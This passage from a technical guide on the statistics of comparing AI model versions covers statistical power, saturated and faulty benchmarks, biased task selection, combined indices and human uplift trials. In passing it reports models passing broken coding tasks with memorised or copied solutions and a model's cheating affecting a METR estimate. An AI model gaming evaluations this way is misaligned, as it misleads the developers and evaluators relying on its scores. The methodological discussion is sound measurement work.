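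K = √[(R/T) × (cost of a new task / cost of one attempt by both models)]

R/T is 5.9 in the example. If a new task costs the same as one attempt by both models, the best number of runs per task is two. If it costs ten times as much, the best number is eight. If it costs a hundred times as much, as when an expert writes a task for $500 and the two attempts cost $5 in total, the best number is 24. In that last case, the cheapest test has about 730 tasks and costs less than a quarter as much as running 4,040 tasks once each.

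The answer depends on T, which is hard to estimate accurately from a small pilot. If T were 0.05 instead of 0.03, the minimum detectable gain with 500 tasks would be at least 2.8 points, however many times each task was run, and detecting a two-point gain would take at least 980 tasks. A developer who is unsure of T should lean towards adding tasks rather than runs, because more tasks reduce both kinds of noise. With several runs per task, each task's result is a solve rate instead of a single success or failure, so the tester should replace McNemar's test with one based on the standard error of the average difference in solve rates, as Miller recommends.

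### Stopping a test early

A developer can sometimes save money by checking the result halfway through. In a procedure that Wei and colleagues describe, the developer collects half of the planned ratings and stops if the p-value is below 0.029, because the difference is already clear, or above 0.5, because more data will probably not make the difference significant. Otherwise, the developer collects the rest and applies the 0.029 threshold again. The threshold is stricter than 0.05 because testing twice at 0.05 would raise the false-alarm rate to about 8%. In their data, the procedure reduced costs by 18% at the same power.

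The same method works for benchmark tasks, as long as the tester decides in advance when to check the results and runs the tasks in random order. A test that stays valid when the tester can check at any time needs many more tasks. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, it required 2.15 times as many questions.

Stopping because the p-value is above 0.5 makes sense for a developer who hopes to claim an improvement, since there is probably little to claim, but not for one who wants to rule out a rise in a dangerous capability. After half of the 4,040 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would still extend two points on either side of the estimate, so it would often include the rise the developer wants to rule out.

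### How often published comparisons fall short

In 2020, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* compared the gains that papers claimed on several GLUE tests with the gains that those tests could detect:

| Test | Questions | Minimum detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
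| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

Researchers were using the three smallest tests to claim improvements that those tests could not reliably detect. The minimum detectable gains are estimates, because they depend on a prediction of how often the best model and its challenger would agree. By the same method, only 46% of the past comparisons examined in the paper would have had adequate power.

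The problem has outlasted those benchmarks. Of Kotawala's 40 comparisons, which paired five open models on four tasks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard, the 11 that fell short of 80% power for the observed gap all had gaps of 5 points or less:

| Observed gap | Comparisons | Too few questions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Kotawala calls such pairs unresolved, but the gap between them can still be statistically significant. For example, ultiima-72B-v1.5 leads Qwen2.5-72B by 0.86 points on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions (p = 0.007), although detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 13,086 questions. As Kotawala acknowledges, the label adds no information about a single pair beyond the p-value. It is useful for planning how large the next benchmark should be.

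When Kotawala allowed for clustering by MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, the number of unresolved pairs among neighbours in its top ten rose from 4 to 6 of 9. Clustering multiplies the required number of questions by about

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the average number of questions per cluster and r is the correlation, within a cluster, of the differences between the two models. MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject, so even a tiny r matters. One pair had a gap of 6.6 points, which 433 independent questions would be enough to detect. Its r was only 0.036, but that raised the requirement to 13,621, because the leading model's advantage was concentrated in certain subjects.

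This adjustment suits a claim about academic subjects in general, of which these 14 are a sample, but it is too strict for a claim about these 14 alone. The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how the analyst groups the questions, and other groupings by subject or difficulty left between 5 and 9. Kotawala presents the analysis as a sensitivity check, not a final verdict.

Models that answer questions about long videos cannot take in every frame, so researchers look for better ways to choose a few. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) puts the gains they typically report at 1 to 5 points. Lin compared several selection methods with evenly spaced frames, using the same model throughout. Of the 200 test questions, 17.5% to 27.5% were discordant, meaning that one method answered correctly and the other did not. The minimum detectable gain was therefore 8.3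 to 10.4 points, larger than the gains typically reported.

On Lin's 200 development questions, one selection method beat evenly spaced frames by 3.5 points. On the full set of 900 questions, it led by 1.2 points, which was not significant. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 from the 900 questions. The method did worse than evenly spaced frames in 35.8% of them, and only 2.8% gave a significant result. New sets of 200 questions would vary even more, since these subsets all came from the same 900.

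The published gains in the audit came from sets of 500 to 2,700 questions, so the audit does not show that other researchers relied on tests as small as Lin's own 200-question set. But if the share of discordant questions were similar, the smallest detectable gain would be about 5 to 7 points with 500 questions and about 2 to 3 points with 2,700. Several of the published gains would still be at or below those limits.

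### When the benchmark is small

The formulas above assume that chance errors follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of tasks but not for 20. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often standard confidence intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The intervals were less reliable on smaller benchmarks, and resampling the data (the bootstrap) did not fix this.

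The usual formula fails most obviously when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model solves none of 20 dangerous tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval, an older formula, extends to about 16%. So does a simple Bayesian interval, which treats every possible score as equally likely before updating on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one for a single model's score, and standard software can calculate both.

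McNemar's test has a similar weakness when there are few discordant tasks. If the new model wins five and loses none, the statistic is 5, which is above the significance threshold of 3.84. But two equally good models would split five discordant tasks this way, in one direction or the other, 6.25% of the time. The exact version of the test calculates this probability directly, treating each discordant task as a fair coin toss, and by that calculation the result is not significant. Significance in the exact test requires at least six discordant tasks, and if there are only six, the same model must win them all.

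A benchmark with hundreds of tasks can still be too small for the normal approximation. If two versions disagree on 2% of 500 tasks, the comparison depends on only ten results. The choice of test can also matter in larger samples when the result is borderline. In the HellaSwag comparison, where gemma-7B won 295 of the discordant questions and lost 249, the p-value is 0.049 under McNemar's test and 0.054 under the exact test. The exact test is slightly too cautious. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 tasks, its median power was 76%, compared with 79% for McNemar's test.

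For small paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method. The software draws thousands of combinations of the two models' true scores and the correlation between their results, and weights each combination by how well it explains the observed counts. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two scores. The same draws give the probability that the new model is better, which most people find easier to interpret than a p-value. In the simulations, this method had far more accurate coverage on small benchmarks than the standard alternatives.

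Those simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true scores from the same distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues varied the distribution, the method generally did no worse than the normal approximation and often did better. However, its starting assumption poorly fits successive versions of a model. If each model's score is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the average gap between two models is 33 points, whereas a developer usually expects a gap of a few points. With only 20 tasks, that assumption can noticeably affect the result, so the developer should also repeat the analysis with an assumption of smaller gaps and report both results.

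*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes how developers can plan a small test by simulation. They choose a probability for each of the four cells in the table of wins and losses, generate thousands of simulated benchmarks, and apply the planned test to each one. The power is the share of simulated benchmarks that give a significant result in the right direction. The simulation takes a few minutes on a laptop and works for exact tests, for which the formulas in this section are only approximate.

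Better intervals describe the uncertainty of a small test more accurately, but they do not make the test more sensitive. With the variance in the example and one run per task, a test of 100 tasks can detect a gain of about 13 points, while a test of 20 tasks can detect only gains of nearly 30 points or more.

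## Choosing tasks and scores that can still show a gain

Even a very large benchmark can fail to show an improvement if it is saturated, meaning that both versions already solve nearly all of its tasks. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a rise from 96% to 97% takes about 2,700 paired tasks, compared with about 190 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

The rise from 96% to 97% may represent about three quarters as much progress, even though it is only a tenth as large in percentage points. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On a logistic curve, which is the usual choice for this shape, an improvement that takes one model from 96% to 97% would take another from 50% to about 57%. The first rise takes about 2,700 tasks to detect, and the second only about 350. Near the top, the two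 versions disagree on fewer tasks, which reduces the noise, but the gain shrinks faster than the noise does. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so a rise from 3% to 4% also takes about 2,700 tasks to detect.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is now saturated. The current version has 43 problems, 41 of them private, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so a successor could beat it by one problem at most. A significant gain takes at least six discordant tasks, so no future model can show a significant gain over Astra with one run each. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reported that Astra had solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI model, and that Epoch had declared the set saturated.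 Benchmarks typically last one to three years before saturating, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

Harder problems can leave a tester with too few successes to compare. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Resolving an open conjecture is remarkable, but two wins and no losses are far from statistically significant (p = 0.5), and the other four systems can't be ranked from these results. To significantly beat a system that solved none, a new version would have to solve at least six problems (about 9%).

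Saturation is especially risky when a developer wants to rule out a rise in a dangerous capability. If the old version already solves nearly every dangerous task in the test, the new one can score only slightly higher, however much it has improved. Tasks that are too hard can also give false reassurance. If both versions score zero, the new one may still have become much more capable without reaching the level the tasks require.

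Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and both versions always solve 300 of them and never solve another 100. Only the remaining 100 can show a difference. The other 400 cost money to run but add almost no sensitivity, so the tester could drop most of them and spend the money on new tasks of medium difficulty. Keeping some easy tasks makes sense in case the new version has got worse at them. The tester should also report which tasks remain, because a gain of ten tasks is two percentage points on a 500-task benchmark but ten on a 100-task one.

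### Faulty tasks

Some tasks go unsolved because they are broken. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and a model passes a task only if its code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. In one task, the hidden tests call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the instructions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

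If those 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so later models would have only about three points left to gain. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it provides little evidence about faults in the other 362, such as tests that accept wrong answers.

Models can also pass faulty tasks by reproducing memorised solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over six months. A new version could therefore score higher than an old one just by having memorised more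 of the benchmark.

Faulty tasks that neither version can pass do moderate harm to a comparison. If they make up 30% of a benchmark, a two-point gain on the sound tasks shrinks to 1.4 points across the whole benchmark, and the tester needs about 43% more tasks to detect it. Faulty tasks that a version can pass for the wrong reason are worse, because they bias the comparison and adding more tasks of the same kind does not remove the bias.

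OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Of those, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass.

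The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. At least 56 to 105 of the solved tasks must therefore have been broken, which is 8 to 14 points of the score. Some of their solutions were probably incomplete, since the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Others may have been copied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' saved history.

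Expert-written problems also contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Backlist's second-hand summary, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A benchmark with many errors can therefore rank models reasonably well but mismeasure the gaps between them.

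How a tester repairs a benchmark can favour one model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two repairs from January 2026, when the set had 48 problems. The first corrected the grader, so Epoch could regrade the saved answers. The second corrected a problem statement, so Epoch reran that problem, but only for models that had scored above 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, worth about four points. Skipping the weaker models saved money and probably changed little, but it gave only the stronger models another chance.

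Reviewing only the new version's failures creates a similar bias, because it removes faults that hurt the new version and leaves those that hurt the old one. Reviewers should examine both versions' failures, along with a sample of successes, without knowing which model produced which answer.

### Picking tasks that the old model failed

If a developer avoids saturation by keeping only the tasks that the old version failed, the new version can appear much better even when it is no better. Suppose the old version solves each task with probability one half, and the developer runs it once and keeps the failures. Its recorded score on those tasks is zero, but an identical new model will solve about half of them, so it will appear about 50 points better.

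Requiring more failures helps only if the tasks differ in difficulty. In the example above, every task has the same chance of success, so the false gain stays at 50 points even if the developer keeps only tasks that the old version failed ten times. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the false gain is 33 points after one failure, 14 after five and 8 after ten. Ten failures in a row are good evidence that a task is hard, but the old version will still have failed some of the tasks by chance.

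A model can solve different problems from one run to the next. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice on FrontierMath Tier 4, and it solved six problems each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs together solved eight, so each solved two that the other missed. If Epoch had kept only the 42 problems that the model failed in one run, the same model would have scored about 5% on them in the other, which would look like a gain from zero. The two runs used different harnesses, which may explain part of the change.

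Selecting only tasks that the old version passed creates a false decline in the new version's score. Selection can also distort safety tests, because developers often collect jailbreaks that worked on the old model and try them on the new one. If each prompt works half the time, an identical model will resist about half of the collection, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the safeguards have improved.

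The remedy is to select tasks on one set of runs, discard those results, and run both versions again on the selected tasks. The old version will usually score higher than it did during selection, because the rerun removes the bad luck that lowered its earlier score. In the example, both versions would score about 50% on the rerun.

Rerunning does not remove every bias. Suppose each version always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, but which tasks one version solves is unrelated to which the other solves. The two versions are equally good, but on the tasks the old version fails, it will score zero on every rerun while the new version scores about 50%. The developer could honestly report that the new version solves many tasks the old one cannot, but not that it is better overall.

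Selecting tasks with a third model avoids this problem by treating the two versions alike, provided that the third model is no more similar to the old version than to the new one. An older model from the same family may share the old version's weaknesses. The developer can also treat the versions alike by making trial runs of both, keeping the tasks that they solve between 20% and 80% of the time on average, and then testing both again on those tasks.

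### Scores with more information than pass or fail

A pass-or-fail score gives a nearly complete answer the same mark as a blank page. Suppose a job has ten independent requirements and the old version meets each one half the time. It will meet all ten in about one job in a thousand. If the new version meets each requirement 55% of the time, its pass rate rises from 0.1% to 0.25%, and a test with separate task sets would need about 11,000 jobs per model to detect the change. If the score is instead the share of requirements met, about 160 jobs per model are enough. The difference is smaller if the requirements within a job tend to be met or missed together.

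Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, has a partial-credit score of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5. With 122 tasks, a 5.2-point lead is significant if the per-task differences between the two versions' scores have a standard deviation below about 29 points. If tasks were marked pass or fail, and the two versions had mid-range scores and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the lead would have to be about 9 points to be significant.

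The lead over Fable 5.2 is harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks but Fable 5.2's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. If Astra averaged 40 points higher or lower on those nine tasks than on the rest, they moved its overall score by about three points. Scoring both models on the 113 shared tasks would remove this discrepancy.

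Partial credit can reward unusable work. A legal memo might meet nine requirements out of ten and still be worthless because it cites a case that does not exist. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, gives such a memo zero on its main score. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities has reason to use both partial credit and pass-or-fail scores, since partial credit can give early warning of progress, while a pass shows that the model can complete the whole task.

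Completion time can still separate two versions that both solve every task. If the ratio of the two versions' times varies by a factor of about 1.6 from task to task (a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms), about 180 paired tasks are enough to detect a 10% change. But times depend on how busy the provider's servers are, so counting tokens is often safer. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal GDPval v2 benchmark and scored 6.2 points higher.

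Failed attempts have no completion time, and leaving them out can make a better model look slower. Suppose the old version solves ten easy tasks in five minutes each. The new version solves the same ten just as quickly, plus five hard ones in 20 minutes each. Its average time is ten minutes, twice that of the old version. The tester should compare times only on tasks that both versions solve, and report the solve rates separately.

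For writing and conversation, where there may be no correct answer, people can choose the better of two responses. The number of independent comparisons needed to detect a win rate of w is about

7.85 × 0.25 / (w − 0.5)²

Distinguishing a 60% win rate from an even 50% takes about 200 comparisons, a 55% win rate about 785, and a 52% win rate about 4,900. On Arena's rating scale, a 52% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 14 points. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, so 4,900 votes from 50 people on 100 prompts provide much less information than 4,900 independent votes. Voters may also prefer a longer or more agreeable answer to a more accurate one, so a change in tone can raise the win rate.

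Log-probabilities measure how likely a model considers the correct answer, even if it would have given a different one. A common version is bits per byte, the negative logarithm (to base 2) of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes, so lower values are better. If a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 1% to 10%, its accuracy may stay at zero while its bits per byte halve. This score can penalise a model that would give a correct answer in different words. Like the probability scores that Miller recommends, it does not suit models that reason before answering, and many commercial services do not provide the probabilities it requires.

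### Measuring signal and noise

A developer can use past results to find which benchmarks and scores separate models well. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, did this for 30 benchmarks and several hundred open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. They defined noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, divided by that model's average. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scores spanned 1.7 points across the final 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models.

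Heineman and colleagues then tested whether the ratio of signal to noise predicts how useful a benchmark is. Researchers often train small models on different collections of text and use the best collection for a large model, which works only if the large models would rank in the same order as the small ones. The study compared 25 collections in pairs and measured decision accuracy, which is how often the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy correlated with the ratio of signal to noise (a correlation of 0.79) but not with signal or noise alone.

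Switching from the usual scores to bits per byte produced the largest improvements:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (math) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
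| MMLU (knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50%, so the usual scores on the two math benchmarks were useless for choosing between collections. The small models solved almost none of the problems, but the probabilities they gave the correct answers still differed. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of benchmarks.

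Averaging scores over the final checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, though several individual benchmarks got slightly worse. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, instead of all of them, also raised decision accuracy, by 2.6 points. Some of the discarded subjects were probably faulty, since ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. The 2.6-point gain might be smaller on new models, because Heineman and colleagues found that 16 subjects worked best by comparing results for many subset sizes.

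A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio may still fail to separate two successive versions. The signal depends on the best and worst models in the group, which may be far apart, and the noise comes from training checkpoints rather than repeated attempts by a finished model. The ratio also changes with model ability, so a benchmark that separates small models well may be saturated for the latest commercial ones. A developer could adapt the ratio by dividing the typical score gap between its last few releases by the standard error of the difference between two versions.

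### Combining benchmarks

If the new version has improved on all the benchmarks, combining them makes the improvement easier to detect. Suppose it gains two points on each of ten unrelated benchmarks, and each measured difference has a standard error of two points. A single benchmark will show a significant gain about 17% of the time, while the average of all ten will show one about 89% of the time.

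A simple average works only while the benchmarks stay the same and remain unsaturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* launched with nearly 40 benchmarks, can also compare models that never took the same tests. It gives each benchmark a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the steepness of the curve. All three are estimated together from all the available scores. If an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, they can still be compared through other models that were tested on some of each one's benchmarks.

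According to Epoch AI, a benchmark whose score rises steeply with ability separates models well over a narrow range of ability and then saturates quickly, while one with a shallower curve works over a wider range. Scores near 0% or 100% barely affect the estimate of a model's ability, because many different abilities predict almost the same score. Epoch's index has no maximum, and Epoch set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

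The index is better suited to tracking progress over years than to measuring a small gain between two versions. A model needs only four benchmark results to receive a score, and two models may be tested on different benchmarks, which loses the benefit of pairing. New data can change an old model's score even if nobody has retested the model. Some benchmark results come from developers, who may publish their most flattering ones, though Epoch adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. A model trained to do well on popular benchmarks will still score too high.

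A single number can also hide opposite changes. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who chose by the general index would therefore pick Astra, which does worse on coding benchmarks. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes tests that the general one leaves out.

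*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single scale with estimates of four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. Four of its ten runs reached a different solution, which moved the forecast dates for overtaking human groups by months or years. Splitting the index can reveal changes that an average hides, but it leaves less data for each part, and the result can depend more on the statistical model.

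### When a suite runs out of long tasks

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum either, but it is estimated from tasks of limited length. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's expanded suite take a human expert 16 hours or more. If one version solved all five and the other solved none, the difference would still not be significant. For a model that solves all five, the Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 57% to 100%.

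Estimates beyond 16 hours therefore depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve and on results from shorter tasks, where strong models differ little. If β, the steepness of METR's curve, is 0.6, doubling a model's horizon from 20 hours to 40 has this effect on its chance of success:

| Length of task for a human expert | Horizon of 20 hours | Horizon of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 90% |
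| 4 hours | 72% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 53% | 63% |

The difference is largest for the 16-hour tasks, which are also the rarest, so a few lucky or disputed results can change the estimate enormously. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating.

Extending the range requires new long tasks, and someone has to time humans on each one. If 50 new tasks take an expert 20 hours each, timing one attempt at each takes 1,000 hours, or $100,000 at $100 an hour. A tester who cannot afford this can still report a lower limit, such as "at least 16 hours". If both versions are above that limit, the suite cannot show which is better, and a developer who wants to rule out an increase on longer tasks needs a different test.

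## Comparing versions in studies with human participants

An uplift study measures what people achieve with a model, which can differ widely from what the model does by itself on a benchmark, because a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the model is wrong. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups and give every group the same tasks and the same amount of time. One group can use the new model, and the other, the control group, cannot. Graders mark the work without knowing which group it came from. The difference between the groups' average results is the estimated effect of access to the model.

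Uplift can be negative, despite its name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word does not specify a study's design, the quantity the study estimates or the direction of the effect. That quantity depends most on what the control group is allowed to use.

### Three possible control groups

| The control group has | The study estimates | It helps to answer |
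|---|---|---|
| The internet only | The new model's whole effect, including help that older models already gave | How much more can people do than without AI? |
| The internet and the previous model | What the new version adds for users of the old one | Is the upgrade worthwhile, or riskier? |
| The internet and the strongest public system | What the new model adds to what anyone can already use | Would releasing it make a difference? |

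Anthropic has explained its use of internet-only control groups by saying that a study should compare AI with the "most easily accessible alternative". For many people, that alternative is now a free chatbot, so by Anthropic's criterion, a control group that represents ordinary practice should have access to one.

Researchers can still keep a control group from using AI, but it takes some effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, suggests restricting certain search engines and websites, and warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after study hours. Strict blocking gives a cleaner estimate of what AI adds, but the control group then resembles people from before chatbots, which makes it much like a fixed-year baseline.

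The new model's effect looks smaller if the control group isn't fully blocked from using it. Suppose 5% of people succeed with the internet and 30% with the new model. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses the new model, the control group's success rate rises to 10%. The measured effect falls from 25 points to 20, and the study needs about 59 people per group to detect it instead of 33.

Giving the control group an older model avoids some of this policing, but researchers then have to match the two models' safeguards. In misuse studies, they often remove the new model's safeguards to find out what it could do. If the older model keeps its safeguards, the measured difference includes the effect of removing them as well as the effect of the new version.

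### How many participants each comparison needs

The formula for separate task sets also works for people, with n as the number of participants in each group:

| Control group succeeds | Group with the new model succeeds | Participants per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 33 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 25% | 30% | 1,250 |

The first row could describe a comparison between a new model and the internet alone, and the other two rows could describe comparisons between a new model and an older one. With so few successes, the formula gives figures that are slightly too low, and exact tests would raise the first two to about 40 and 470.

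Studies with human participants cost far more than benchmark tests. In one laboratory trial, described below, each participant could attend for up to 156 hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, wages for a trial of that length would total about $260,000 with 33 people per group and about $3.4 million with 430 per group, before any laboratory expenses.

Most studies are too small to compare similar models. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discussed 16 uplift studies with the people running them and found a median size of 110 participants. Two groups of 55 can detect a rise from 5% to about 23%, or from 50% to about 75%.

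Small studies can also miss rare successes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a starting point for detecting successes that occur about 1% of the time. With 100 people, there is still a 37% chance that nobody in the group succeeds. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires about 300 people, and a single success would not show whether the previous model could have given the same help.

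If graders give scores instead of a pass or fail, the number of participants needed in each group is about

15.7 × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of scores between participants and d is the true difference between the groups. With a standard deviation of 13 points, detecting a five-point difference takes about 106 people per group.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks themselves.

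Before random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. The 76 people in the control group could use only the internet, and firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search engines. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Staff assessed the results without knowing who was in which group. In an exit survey, four members of the control group admitted occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

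The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

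The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them, but the control group's rate was 6.6%. They calculate that, at this rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%. Detecting that rise with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 400 people per group.

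Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1 as well as 1.5 and 2, so the trial neither shows a benefit nor rules out a moderate one. Under the model, the effect has an 85.5% probability of being positive, and a tripling of the success rate is unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the result applies to mid-2025 models used by beginners, 40% of whom never uploaded an image.

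Intermediate outcomes can help when few people finish. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Detecting that difference in success rates with 80% power still takes about 200 people per group.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of these, the group with AI models had a higher completion rate than the group without them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps involved the same people, and anyone who got stuck early in a task missed its later steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further.

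Researchers comparing two versions could use steps that about half of participants complete, since these leave room for improvement and produce enough successes to analyse. They should choose the steps before seeing the results. They should also report how many people finish, because a new version might help people start sooner without helping more of them finish.

### Anthropic's trials with small groups

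In July 2025, a Future of Life Institute comparison of seven AI developers listed a human uplift trial for only one of them, Anthropic. In that trial, which Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans:

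| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

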